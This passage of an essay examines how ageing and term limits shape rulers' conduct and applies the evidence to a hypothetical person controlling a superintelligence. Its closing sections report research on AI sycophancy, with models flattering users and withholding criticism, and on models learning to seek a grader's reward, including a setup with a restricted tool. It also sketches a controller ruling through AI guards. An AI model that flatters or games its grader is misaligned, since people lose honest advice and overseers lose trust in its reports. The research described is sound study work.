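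They expected waiting to matter only in what they call weakly institutionalised autocracies, where a ruler has no party, army or royal family to answer to and often leaves only by dying or being overthrown. Officers in a military regime can replace their leader, and ruling parties usually have ways of arranging a succession, so nobody in those regimes needs to wait for a death. In a monarchy, the ruler's death just puts a relative on the throne.

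| Type of government | Years in which a conflict broke out | Years in which the leader changed | Change in the odds of conflict for each extra year of the leader's age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly institutionalised autocracy | 3.1% | 11% | −5%* |
| Military | 4.0% | 14% | +2% |
| Single-party | 2.2% | 6% | 0% |
| Monarchy | 1.0% | 6% | +27%* |
| Democracy | 1.5% | 24% | 0% |

\* statistically significant

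In weakly institutionalised autocracies, the odds of a new conflict are about a third as high under a ruler who is 20 years older. When Magni Berton and Panel analysed all the countries together, the odds fell by closer to 3% with each year of age, which would roughly halve them over 20 years. Both estimates control for time in office. The large figure for monarchies is based on only six conflicts, five of which broke out around a change of ruler, so it probably reflects fights over the succession.

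An unageing ruler would lose this protection. The ruler's opponents, like people living under a dynasty, would have no natural end to the regime to wait for. This need not lead to constant rebellion, since monarchies had the fewest conflicts of all the regimes in the data. But those monarchies were also richer and longer established than the weakly institutionalised autocracies, which may be why so few people rebelled.

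### How much longer would dictators rule?

Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025) reports Xi Jinping's remark that people could soon live to 150 and Vladimir Putin's that continual organ transplants could bring immortality. But a ruler who doesn't age can still fall to a coup. If the yearly risks stay constant,

expected years of rule = 1 / (removal risk + risk of natural death)

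The table assumes that a ruler who ages has a 2% yearly risk of natural death and that one who doesn't age has none. This treats all natural deaths as the result of ageing, which is close to true for old rulers.

| Yearly removal risk | Expected rule with ageing | Expected rule without ageing | Chance that an unageing ruler lasts 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 10 years | 12.5 years | 0.02% |
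| 4% | 17 years | 25 years | 2% |
| 0.5% | 40 years | 200 years | 61% |
| 0.1% | 48 years | 1,000 years | 90% |

If a ruler's annual risk of being overthrown is 8%, stopping ageing adds only two and a half years to their expected rule, because somebody will probably overthrow them long before old age becomes a problem. If the risk is 0.5%, stopping ageing makes their expected rule five times as long. Ageing therefore matters most for the rulers who are hardest to remove, and a controller would be one of them if a superintelligence could protect them from coups and revolts.

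The top row is close to how dictatorships have worked. In Magni Berton and Panel's data, the leader changed, through death or otherwise, in 6% to 14% of years, depending on the type of autocracy.

The lower rows understate the contrast, because with a constant 2% risk of death, one ruler in eight would live another century. A real man of 50 has about thirty years left, so at a removal risk of 0.5% he could expect to rule for about 27 years rather than 40.

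Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute in 2018, has estimated how much longer authoritarian leaders would stay in power if they didn't age. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, he described fitting a Cox proportional hazards model to political scientists' databases of leaders. Such a model estimates how much each factor, such as age, multiplies a leader's risk of losing power at any given time. When he used it to simulate a world where authoritarian leaders didn't age, their average time in power rose by four years, from about twelve.

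According to Sandberg, few dictators die at home in bed. Most lose power to the dangerous people around them, who may eventually get tired of waiting. The risk of losing power drops after the early years of rule, then slowly rises again, partly because of age.

Sandberg's figures fit the simple formula well. If rulers last 12 years on average and would last 16 without ageing, the formula gives a removal risk of 6.25% a year and a risk from ageing of about 2% a year. Ageing would then account for about a quarter of all exits from power.

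But Sandberg's estimate assumes that everyone else would behave as they do now. If rivals and rebels stopped waiting for the ruler to die, the removal risk would rise. An increase from 8% to 9% would cut an unageing ruler's expected rule from 12.5 years to 11, removing more than half of the gain from not ageing. However, supporters might become more loyal to a ruler who could reward them indefinitely, which would lower the risk.

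### Would Stalin still be in power?

Caplan is much more worried than Sandberg. In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, Caplan said that Stalin had a programme to make himself immortal. He thinks that if it had worked, there is an 80% chance Stalin would still be ruling the Soviet Union.

Stalin died in 1953, 65 years before the interview. He would have needed a removal risk of only about 0.3% a year to have an 80% chance of still ruling at that point. His chance would have been 1.5% at the 6.25% annual risk implied by Sandberg's averages. So the two disagree mostly about whether Stalin resembled a typical dictator.

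Most dictators have to share power with people who could overthrow them, but a few have had such complete control that anyone who criticised them could expect to be killed. Caplan says that these rulers nearly always stay in power until they die. The exception he names is Pol Pot of Cambodia, whom Vietnam removed by invading. Caplan points out that Cambodia had no nuclear weapons to deter an invasion.

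The historical record is too short to support a figure as high as 80%. Stalin, Mao, Kim Il-sung and Kim Jong-il ruled for a combined total of about 114 years, counting Stalin from 1929, and none of them lost power before death. Even if their risk of removal had been 2.6% a year, there would have been a 5% chance of no removals in that time. At that risk, an unageing Stalin would have had only an 18% chance of lasting until 2018. A list of totalitarian rulers may also leave out some who seemed just as secure and then fell, because complete control is easier to recognise after a ruler has kept it for decades.

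In a 2005 Econlib summary of a book chapter on totalitarianism, Caplan notes that the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century either lost a war or became milder after their leader died. Caplan therefore regards anything that helps to solve the problem of succession as the great technological danger. A leader who never died would solve it completely. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours reports Caplan's estimate of a 5% chance of perpetual totalitarianism within the next thousand years, but considers the risk much lower. Caplan's estimate covers other causes besides life extension, such as better surveillance and a single world government.

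### The rare dictator who can't be removed

In *Against immortality?*, Owen Cotton-Barratt considers a hypothetical button that would have made people immortal 100, 300 or 1,000 years ago, and would rather not press it. One reason is that many repressive dictators die of natural causes, and an immortal one might have conquered the world and kept control of it forever.

When a reader pointed to Sandberg's figures, Cotton-Barratt found them only somewhat reassuring, because the danger comes from exceptional dictators rather than average ones. Perhaps 2% of dictators could work out how to hold their country for more than a thousand years, and the data might not be rich enough to show this.

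Suppose that 980 of 1,000 dictators face a removal risk of 8% a year and the other 20 face a risk of 0.1%. With ageing, they rule for about 11 years on average, and the 20 low-risk dictators account for 9% of the total years of rule. Without ageing, the average rises to 32 years and those 20 account for 62% of the total. About 18 of the 1,000 would still be in power after a century, almost all of them from the low-risk group.

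This group would be very hard to identify in advance. A sample of several hundred dictators would contain only a handful of them, and each would die of old age before anyone could see how long they could have held power. Sandberg's average could be right for nearly every dictator and still leave out most of the danger. But the data don't show that any dictator has had a removal risk as low as 0.1%, and the 2% figure is only an example.

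Another reader replied that life extension would also save great scientists and reformers, who would far outnumber the dictators and could work together against them. Cotton-Barratt agreed that making people immortal today would probably turn out fine and would be much safer than doing it a thousand years ago, but worried that a dictator would target the people who seemed most threatening.

### What a dictator's death changes

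If a dictatorship usually survives its ruler's death, stopping ageing might make less difference than these arguments imply. In *When Dictators Die*, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz argue that most changes of leader create an opportunity for regime change, but death in office does not.

A regime that survives its ruler's death can still treat people very differently afterwards. Econlib notes that the Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, although the Communist Party stayed in power until 1991. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. Successors don't always relax their predecessors' rule, as North Korea shows, but a natural death gives a country a chance of a better ruler. A country with frequent coups will get such chances anyway, but death may be the only one if nobody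 can remove the ruler.

An unageing ruler would also have more to lose from reform. Suppose a free press would help the economy but raise the ruler's removal risk from 0.5% to 1% a year. This would reduce expected rule from 40 years to 33 for a ruler who ages, and from 200 years to 100 for one who doesn't. If the removal risk were already 8% a year, the same half-percentage-point increase would shorten either ruler's expected rule by less than a year. So a very secure ruler who stopped ageing would have more reason to invest in the country's future, as Olson argued, but also more reason to block any freedom that might threaten their rule.

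How strongly either reason affects a ruler depends on the ruler's patience. A ruler who values each year 3% less than the one before will care little about what happens in a century. Raising their expected time in power from 40 years to 200 makes the future worth only about 57% more to them. An unageing ruler this impatient might therefore govern much as a secure middle-aged ruler does now.

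## The case for term limits and what they achieve

A ruler whom nobody can remove rules until death. A term limit sets an earlier end, on a date everyone knows in advance. Most limits allow two terms in a row. Some, like that of the United States, then bar the person from the office for good, while others let a former president return after somebody else has served. Paraguay and a few other countries, mostly in Latin America, allow only one term. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) cites a count in which 43% of the world's constitutions limit the chief executive's time in office, and over 60% do where voters elect the president directly.

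### Five arguments for a limit

The most common argument for term limits is that they prevent entrenchment. Rulers can use their office to gain control over the people who should check them, but this takes time. Suppose a country has nine senior judges who each serve 18 years, with one seat falling vacant every two years. A president would appoint four of the nine in eight years and a majority in ten. Aristotle argued in the *Politics* that officials can do less harm in a short time than in a long one, and that long tenure is how tyrannies arise in oligarchies and democracies.

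Limits may also bring in new ideas, because a new leader is less attached to policies that have stopped working. The evidence from close elections supports this, since new leaders changed policy more. But a limit replaces only one person, and the successor may come from the same circle. Mexico's eleven presidents between 1938 and 2000 all came from the same party. Supporters of limits on US state legislators hoped that ordinary citizens would replace career politicians, but Erler found that in California, Colorado and Maine the limits mostly encouraged officeholders to run for higher office.

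Aristotle also argued that citizens who are equals should take turns at ruling and being ruled. He complained that men in his day wanted to hold office all the time for the profits, as if they were ill and only office could keep them healthy. This argument applies even if long rule doesn't make government worse, because a president who governed as well in year thirty as in year one would still be denying everyone else a turn. Aristotle made an exception for a person so superior that the other citizens were not his equals, and thought they should willingly obey him. In a modern country the argument works better for local offices than for the presidency, since if each president served eight years, only about a dozen people would get a turn in a century.

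A limit also lowers the stakes of each contest for power. A party that loses to a president in a final term knows it will face a different opponent next time. Versteeg and colleagues describe a similar effect inside dictatorships, where ambitious officials have less reason to plot if they know the top job will become free. Suppose a ruler must leave in three years and four ministers are equally likely to take over, so each has a 25% chance of gaining power just by waiting. A coup with a 40% chance of success, and death for those who fail, is then far less tempting than if waiting offered nothing. Rivals of an unageing ruler could not wait for the ruler to die of old age, so a term limit would be their only reason to wait.

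Finally, a limit guards against a decline that nobody will report. Woodrow Wilson's wife and doctor hid how ill he was, and advisers who notice that a ruler has stopped listening have good reason to keep quiet. With a fixed end date, nobody has to diagnose the ruler or deliver the bad news. Melnick and colleagues suggest that limits may also be a response to leaders providing less over time. But a limit also removes leaders who are still at their best.

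### Jefferson and Hamilton

The US Constitution of 1787 set no limit on the president's time in office. Thomas Jefferson thought this one of its worst defects. He predicted in a letter to James Madison that voters would always re-elect the president, who would then in effect hold office for life. But George Washington left after two terms, as did Jefferson, and no president served longer until Franklin Roosevelt, who won a third term in 1940 and a fourth in 1944. The Twenty-Second Amendment, ratified in 1951, bars anyone from being elected president more than twice.

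Alexander Hamilton opposed any such limit and made five objections in *Federalist, no. 72*, a newspaper essay of March 1788. The first is that a limit weakens the incentive to govern well, since people work harder when good work can keep them in the job. Even leaders who care most about fame would hesitate to begin a great project if they had to leave it to a successor who might be incompetent or hostile.

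The second is that a fixed end date tempts leaders to misuse power while they have it. A greedy official who must leave will steal as much as he can, whereas the same man might be content with his salary if theft could lose him many more years in office. As Hamilton put it, "His avarice might be a guard upon his avarice." An ambitious official might try to keep power illegally, because he could not keep it legally however well he behaved. Olson made a similar argument about bandits two centuries later, since a term limit shortens a ruler's time horizon just as approaching death does.

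Hamilton also objected that term limits make a country dismiss its leader just when he has learned the job. In a war or other emergency, he argued, the country may lose the one person it needs, and even an equally able replacement would lack experience. A new president also usually brings in new people and new policies, which he thought made government unstable. Finally, he feared having half a dozen former presidents "wandering among the people like discontented ghosts", still wanting an office they could never hold again.

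Óscar Arias of Costa Rica, who had left the presidency in 1990, wanted to return to office. He and his supporters asked the supreme court to strike down the rule that barred him from running again, and the court did so in 2003. Arias won the 2006 election, served one term and left on time. His return weakened the term limit but didn't endanger the country.

Hamilton's trust in re-election assumes that voters can remove a president who governs badly. A ruler who controls the elections doesn't need to govern well to stay in office, so a term limit takes away much less of the incentive to do so. The ruler would still be tempted to steal before leaving.

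### Do leaders behave worse in a final term?

US governors provide a good test because some states limit their terms and others don't. *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices* (Besley and Case, 1995) compared governors who could run again with those who couldn't, from 1950 to 1986. Taxes and spending changed when the limit applied, but only under Democratic governors. According to a later survey, discussed below, both were higher. Besley and Case also found that state incomes were lower in these periods. But when they extended the data to the mid-1990s, they found that the effect had gradually disappeared, and they could not explain why.

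Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, traced the puzzle to the length of the limits. In the early postwar years, most governors who faced a limit could serve only one term. Nearly a third of the states later moved to two terms, and only Virginia still has a one-term limit. A governor in a second and final term has less reason to make an effort, but is more likely to be competent, because incompetent governors are less likely to win re-election.

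The table uses illustrative numbers in a simplified version of their model. Half of new governors are competent. Competent governors always get good results if they make an effort, and get them 60% of the time if they don't. Incompetent governors never get good results. Voters re-elect only governors who got good results, and competent governors make an effort only if they can run again.

| Chance of good results | Governor can run again | Governor cannot run again |
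|---|---|---|
| First term | 50% | 30% |
| Second term | 100% | 60% |

In the 1950s, a typical governor who couldn't run again was in a first and only term and had a 30% chance of good results, compared with 50% for other new governors. By the 1990s, such a governor was usually in a second term and had a 60% chance. A simple comparison with new governors would by then make the limit look harmless, even though a governor who can't run again still makes less effort.

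Alt and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing governors in the same term who could and could not run again, and governors in different terms who faced the same incentives. They compared each state with itself over time and allowed for national changes and state trends. Economic growth was higher, and taxes, spending and borrowing costs were lower, under governors who could run again. The same was true under second-term governors compared with first-term ones. The two effects were similar in size.

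Lower taxes and spending aren't always signs of better government, and a governor has limited influence over growth. Borrowing costs are more convincing evidence, because lenders lose money if they misjudge a state. The advantage of second-term governors reflects both experience and survivor bias, so it doesn't show how much a given governor improved. It also isn't evidence of how governors would perform in a fifth or sixth term.

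Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, measured theft more directly. Brazil's federal government chose municipalities by lottery and audited how they had spent federal money. Mayors could serve only two terms in a row. Those who could run again misappropriated 27% less than those who couldn't. The gap was larger where voters had less information and courts were less likely to punish corruption.

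But every mayor in a second consecutive term was also in a final one, so the extra theft might come from longer tenure. Ferraz and Finan therefore looked at first-term mayors with earlier political experience, and inexperience did not seem to explain the result. Still, a mayor who has held other offices hasn't had years to build contacts with local contractors.

*Tenure in Office and Public Procurement* (Coviello and Gagliarducci, 2017) examines how Italian mayors' time in office affected the contracts their towns awarded. When Italy introduced a two-term limit, terms already begun did not count, so some mayors could serve one more term than later mayors. Longer tenure led to worse contracts, which is consistent with growing collusion between officials and local firms. So, at least for mayors, there is causal evidence that both longer tenure and the loss of re-election can make conduct worse.

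Weaker incentives don't always hurt the public. *Distributive Politics and Electoral Incentives* (Aidt and Shvets, 2011) found that members of seven US state legislatures brought less state money to their districts when they couldn't run again. This may have hurt their own voters but helped taxpayers elsewhere. Another possible benefit, according to Smart and Sturm's *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability*, is that politicians who can win only one more term have less to gain from hiding unpopular views. Voters can then see in the first term what these politicians are really like and reject the ones they disagree with. In the paper's model, this can make a two-term limit better for voters than no limit.

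### Why a last term and a long rule can both do harm

A shorter term limit gives leaders less time to build up the control that makes long rule harmful. But it also means the country is more often governed by a leader in a final term, which is harmful because that leader has no future in office to protect.

Suppose a leader's performance falls by d points with each further term, and by another f points in a final term. If every leader serves the full N terms that the law allows, then

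average loss = d(N − 1)/2 + f/N

The table sets d at 5 and f at 15. These numbers are only for illustration.

| Terms allowed | Loss from long tenure | Loss from final terms | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 11.3 |
| 8 | 17.5 | 1.9 | 19.4 |

Two or three terms are best here. If new leaders also lose 10 points in their first term because they are learning the job, three terms are best. If performance falls by only 1 point a term, the best limit is five or six terms. The small effects of tenure that Melnick and colleagues found are weak support for such generous limits, because their estimates hold institutions constant and the main purpose of a limit is to prevent leaders from changing institutions.

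For a ruler who doesn't need to win fair elections, f is probably smaller and d may be larger, which favours a short limit. Limits therefore have the greatest downsides in countries where voters can already remove a bad leader, and do the most good in countries where voters can't. Unfortunately, limits are also hardest to enforce in the second group.

### How rulers get round limits

Versteeg and colleagues looked for every case from 2000 to August 2018 in which a president's last permitted term was due to end. They found 234 cases in 106 countries and 60 attempts to evade the limit, about one for every four cases. They themselves put the share at a third of leaders who reached the end of their term, and at about half outside the strongest democracies. In 46 of the 60 attempts, the leader had first come to power through an election.

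| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Getting a court to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a successor the leader could control | 6 | 2 |
| Adopting a new constitution and restarting the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delaying elections | 3 | 3 |

None of these leaders simply ignored the constitution. An earlier survey, *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, 2011), found nine cases of leaders doing so between 1870 and 1993. A president who changes the rules first can claim to be obeying them, and gives opponents no obvious violation to protest.

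Some amendments benefit one person. A 2015 amendment in Rwanda limited future presidents to two five-year terms, but gave Paul Kagame one more seven-year term before the new limit applied to him, so he could stay until 2034. Others loosen the limit in stages. Emomali Rahmon of Tajikistan was due to leave in 2006, but a 2003 referendum let him run twice more, and in 2016 he removed the limit on his own rule.

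Controlling a successor is the riskiest method, because the successor gains the powers of the office and may decide to use them. Vladimir Putin managed it with Dmitry Medvedev, who was president from 2008 to 2012. *Constitutional End Games* (Dixon and Landau 2020) proposes limits that let presidents return after time out of office. It argues that presidents are more likely to obey such limits, and that their absence gives other politicians a chance to grow stronger. Putin's case counts against this proposal, because Russia had such a limit and he obeyed it, but nobody grew strong enough to stop him from returning.

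More recent leaders have used similar methods. In May 2025, Faure Gnassingbé of Togo moved to a new post, president of the council of ministers, which has no term limit. GZERO Media describes the country's actual president as little more than a figurehead. Amending Togo's constitution had required four fifths of the legislature, or two thirds and a referendum. Versteeg and colleagues note that this requirement had earlier blocked an attempt to restore term limits. A rule that makes a constitution hard to amend therefore protects whatever is already in it, including the lack of a term limit.

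In El Salvador, judges ruled in 2021 that Nayib Bukele could seek a second consecutive term, and in July 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits. Alassane Ouattara of Ivory Coast ran for a fourth term in October 2025, at 83, arguing that the 2016 constitution had reset his term count.

The US limit has a possible gap too, because it restricts how often a person may be *elected* president. Versteeg and colleagues describe a scheme by the legal scholar Akhil Amar in which two people swap the presidency and vice presidency, so that one of them might hold power for up to 16 years. *The Twice and Future President* (Mulholland 2025) discusses such loopholes after the Trump Organization began selling "Trump 2028" merchandise and Donald Trump suggested he was open to a third term.

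### What stopped them

Of the 15 failed amendments, 12 failed because of public resistance. Protesters in Paraguay set fire to part of the Congress building in 2017, and President Horacio Cartes gave up his plan to run again. In Burkina Faso in 2014, protesters burned the parliament, and the army then forced Blaise Compaoré to resign after 27 years in power. In Malawi in 2002, a proposal to abolish the limit fell three votes short. President Bakili Muluzi then asked for just one more term, but by then churches, foreign donors and businessmen had joined the opposition, and the plan never got out of committee.

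In Zambia and Nigeria, the presidents' own parties turned against them. Colombia was the only country where a court stopped an attempt, when it barred Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010. Courts helped presidents far more often than they stopped them, playing some part in 30% of the successful attempts.

These figures probably understate how well limits work. Presidents who expect to fail usually don't try, so they don't appear among the 60 attempts. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana, for example, admitted that he had wanted to stay on but knew an attempt would never succeed. Courts may also deter some presidents without ruling against them. So the record is better evidence of what stops a president who has decided to stay than of what makes others leave.

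### Age limits

An age limit deals with decline more directly than a term limit, but does less to prevent entrenchment. With a maximum age of 75, someone who takes power at 40 can stay for 35 years, and someone who takes power at 70 for only five. If a ruler did not age, an age limit would still work as a term limit, though a very long one, but it would lose its medical justification.

The best evidence on age limits comes from US state supreme courts. *Mandatory Retirement for Judges Improved the Performance of U.S. State Supreme Courts* (Ash and MacLeod, 2022) compares courts before and after their states introduced a retirement age of 70, 72 or 75, using decisions from 1947 to 1994. It measures performance mainly by how often later judges cited a court's opinions with approval. These citations show how useful other judges found an opinion, but not whether it was right.

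After states introduced a retirement age for judges, approving citations rose by about 25% to 30% relative to courts without the change. Judges wrote more opinions, and each opinion probably had more influence, though the evidence for greater influence is weaker. The two groups of courts had followed similar trends before the change, which makes it more likely that the retirement age caused the rise. But states chose when to introduce it, and something else may have changed at the same time.

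Replacing old judges with younger ones explains only part of the improvement. The average judge was about four years younger after the change, and a judge's citations fell by about 1% with each year of age, which would account for a 4% rise in citations. Even using the larger declines for the oldest judges, whom the change affected, age would account for a rise of only about 8%.

Much of the rest came from younger judges who were on the court both before and after. Their citations rose by half to two thirds as much as the whole court's. Ash and MacLeod suggest that these younger judges had been helping older colleagues do their work, or that the court had divided the writing of opinions equally and so kept to a pace the slowest judge could manage. The courts could also invite retired judges back part-time, and some evidence suggests that they chose the best ones.

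Ash and MacLeod found that older age predicted fewer citations for judges even after accounting for experience on the court, but experience predicted nothing after accounting for age. Among rulers, tenure seemed to do more harm than age. One likely reason is that a judge has a fixed workload and shares power with several colleagues, so long tenure brings little extra control. If so, an age limit suits judges better than it suits rulers.

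Age limits can be changed as easily as term limits. According to Ballotpedia, 31 US states had a retirement age for judges when Louisiana scheduled a vote in 2026 on raising its own from 70 to 75. Louisiana's judges could not make that change themselves, but a president may be able to. Uganda abolished its term limits in 2005, but Yoweri Museveni, in power since 1986, still faced a maximum age of 75. The legislature removed that limit in 2017, and he won further elections in 2021 and January 2026. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia had the maximum age for presidents raised from 70 to 75 when he was 65.

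### Who can enforce a limit

A term limit helps people act together against a ruler because everyone can tell when it has been broken. Suppose it takes six of ten generals to remove a president, and each thinks the president has gone too far at a different moment. The president can dismiss them one at a time, and six never object at once. But if the constitution requires the president to leave on 1 March and the president stays, all ten can see on 2 March that the president has broken the rule, and each knows the others see it too. This is why limits are harder to ignore than vague promises such as free speech, and why rulers take so much trouble to amend them.

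But a clear limit helps only if the people who see a violation can do something about it. Colombia's court had no soldiers to enforce its ruling, which worked because Uribe accepted it and other officials would have followed it. In Niger in 2009, the constitutional court also ruled against President Mamadou Tandja, who wanted to stay in office. He dissolved the court, held his referendum anyway and remained in power until the army overthrew him the following February.

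The enforcers also need a reason to act. For decades, Mexican presidents left after a single six-year term even though their party dominated the country. They left because each president needed the cooperation of other politicians in the party, who were waiting for their own turn. In China in 2018, 2,958 of 2,964 legislators voted for amendments that removed the limit on Xi Jinping's presidency. The limit had been as clear as Mexico's, but nobody with the power to defend it was willing to.

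A ruler can sometimes buy off or frighten these people, but they can still refuse as long as the ruler depends on them. Compaoré had governed for 27 years and seemed to have the votes he needed, yet he lost power within days once the army stopped protecting him. A term limit on a controller of superintelligence would need enforcers whose refusal still mattered even when the superintelligence could do their jobs.

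## What the evidence implies for a person who controls a superintelligence

Every dictator so far has needed other people to guard the palace, collect the taxes and arrest opponents. A controller of superintelligence might not. Nobody has ever ruled from that position, so any claim about how a controller would behave after two centuries has to argue from rulers we have seen to one we haven't. The simplest version of the argument has four premises:

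1. Long rule makes human rulers govern worse.
2. The causes of this would also act on a controller.
3. Nothing in a controller's situation would offset them.
4. Their effects would keep accumulating for as long as the controller ruled.

If all four hold, even a well-meaning controller who didn't age would end up governing terribly.

The first premise holds for some kinds of conduct and is doubtful for others. Even when Melnick and colleagues compared leaders only with themselves at other times, longer tenure went with less freedom of assembly and more torture, but the effects were small. Economic growth falls as rulers stay longer in young African and Near Eastern states, but apparently not worldwide. Autocrats start more disputes during their first decade in power, though survivor bias could explain some of that.

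There is somewhat better evidence that personal power makes rulers more repressive, and a controller would have that power from the first day. In Melnick and colleagues' data, the size of the winning coalition also mattered far more than tenure. Ordinary dictators spend years trying to free themselves from the allies who could remove them, and most never succeed. A controller would start with the independence that only the most secure dictators achieve. Someone who rejects the first premise entirely can therefore still expect a controller to govern badly.

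### Which causes would still act

We assume that the controller does not age and so avoids the dementia of old age. But the studies gave little reason to blame old age for rulers' worsening conduct, so preventing ageing may not help much, and the controller might keep some of the aggression of youth.

Olson's argument that a longer time horizon improves a ruler's incentives depends on taxpayers doing the work. If a school system costs 5 units a year and raises the country's output by 40, a ruler who takes a fifth of all output gains 8 units and so has a selfish reason to pay for it. If machines did most of the work and schooling raised output by only 10 units, the ruler would gain 2 units, for a net loss of 3, and a longer reign would only add to the losses. A patient controller would invest in machines instead. Rulers of oil states are a partial comparison, since they also get money without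 needing a productive public. Papaioannou and van Zanden found no clear effect of tenure on growth in those states, but institutions there still got worse.

A controller whose guards and officials are all AI systems has no winning coalition to reward. Rulers' conduct therefore can't decline because loyalty takes fewer rewards to keep as tenure lengthens, but a selfish ruler also loses the ordinary reason to provide anything for anyone.

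The effect on repression is harder to predict. In Larcom and colleagues' model, rulers who are certain that nobody can overthrow them don't bother to repress. Tom Davidson writes in his Forethought essay on human takeover that people often treat others badly because they gain something by it, and that a world leader with amazing technology would have less to gain. A person might therefore behave better once their power was secure.

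But a very secure ruler also has more to lose. Suppose a controller values all future years equally and has a 0.1% risk of removal each year. A new form of surveillance that halved that risk would double the expected length of their rule, so they should want it even if it made each year in power almost 50% less enjoyable. For a dictator with an 8% annual risk, the same cut of 0.05 percentage points would be worth giving up only 0.6% of each year's enjoyment. If the controller were less patient, and valued each year 3% less than the one before, they would give up only 1.6%.

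The controller's choice of whom to repress would depend on who was still dangerous. If protesters could never get past an AI army, there would be little point in arresting them. Engineers who could alter the AI would be a threat, as would a foreign state with its own superintelligence. The public might therefore live in relative peace while the few people with access to the system lived in fear of being purged, as Stalin's colleagues did.

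Security also removes a reason for caution, which is why secure leaders start more disputes in Valenzuela Correa and Smith's model. A controller would be permanently secure. A sole controller of the whole world would have no foreign enemies to attack, but could still take enormous risks at home, such as imposing an untested social experiment on everyone.

### Would AI advisers tell the truth?

Good advice could prevent many of these mistakes, but a controller would depend on AI for it. Two common reasons for advisers to lie, fear of prison and bribes from an opponent, might not apply to a superintelligence. But the yes-men in Prendergast's model agree with the boss to earn a bonus, not out of fear. Developers train AI models partly on what users like, which creates a similar incentive to agree.

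Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean excessive agreement with the user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested eleven leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more than humans did. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided against the poster, the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time.

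Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a model. People who got a flattering model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends than those who got a more candid one. They also trusted the flattering model more and rated its answers as 9% better. The flattering model was less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain these results. A controller with such an adviser would hear less about how a policy looked to the people living under it.

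A model might side with users more often than Reddit does because it is more lenient in general. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing each model with itself. Seven models received the same posts twice, once as an account of somebody's conduct and once as a message from the user. One post came from a juror who had recognised the defendant as their old bully, kept quiet about it and pushed for a conviction. When asked to evaluate the narrator, a model called this highly unethical and possibly illegal. When the juror was the user, it suggested only that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial.

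When a model had judged the person to be in the wrong, it withheld that judgment from the user in between 28% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46% (Llama 3.3) of cases. Shifts in the other direction were much rarer. Most models withheld it more often if they had learned that the user was sad, lonely or distressed.

Part of the gap may be innocent, because only the first version of each test asked the model for an evaluation, and people also volunteer less criticism than they give when asked. Even at these rates, a lack of criticism would be evidence that a plan is good. If half of a controller's plans were bad and the adviser could always tell, a plan that drew no criticism would be good 78% of the time with the most candid model and 68% with the least candid.

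A controller could also have an adviser judge the work without knowing whose it was, which Nero could not do. An AI that softens its verdict on the controller's plan might be frank about the same plan if it seemed to come from a stranger.

Long acquaintance may make flattery worse. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of conversations from 38 people. Giving a model a stored profile of the user produced the largest increases in agreement, such as 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ministers similarly learn over the years what a ruler wants to hear. Here too an AI adviser has an advantage over a minister, because a controller can erase its memory or consult a fresh copy. This would work less well after a few centuries, when the controller's speeches might fill the data that every new model learns from.

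Talking to an AI that favors a person's existing view can still improve their decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money, forecasting share prices and dividing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with an AI. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Yet the conversations moved people away from their initial leanings, by 0.22 standard deviations on average, and made their answers more accurate in tasks that had a correct answer. When the researchers told the AI to flatter more, this benefit shrank, and people's choices were as extreme as those made without any AI.

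Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted the opposite, that the AI would push people further in the direction they already leaned. The prediction probably failed because the AI mentioned enough facts and counterarguments to outweigh its own bias. A controller may benefit less, since in the experiments on power described earlier, powerful people gave advice less weight.

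People may want some flattery but not too much, which would explain why the two experiments seem to disagree. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred a flattering model to a candid one, while Conlon and Schwardmann's found an even more flattering model less useful and enjoyable than an ordinarily flattering one. A controller who chose advisers by how pleasant they were to talk to would probably end up with moderate flatterers.

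Removing the flattery could also do harm. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) finds that sycophancy is closely connected to a model's ability to revise its answers when it gets new information. A model that gave no weight to the controller's opinion might also ignore the controller's correct observations.

### Advisers that want a good grade

An AI might also be candid only because it expects candour to earn a good score. During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what the developers wanted, or to work out what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell which of these a model has learned.

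Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents that described the grader as rewarding task completion at any cost and OpenAI's leadership as wanting honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They needed both copies because documents about honesty might make a model more honest just by mentioning the subject, regardless of who was described as wanting honesty. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and found that it couldn't finish its task without it.

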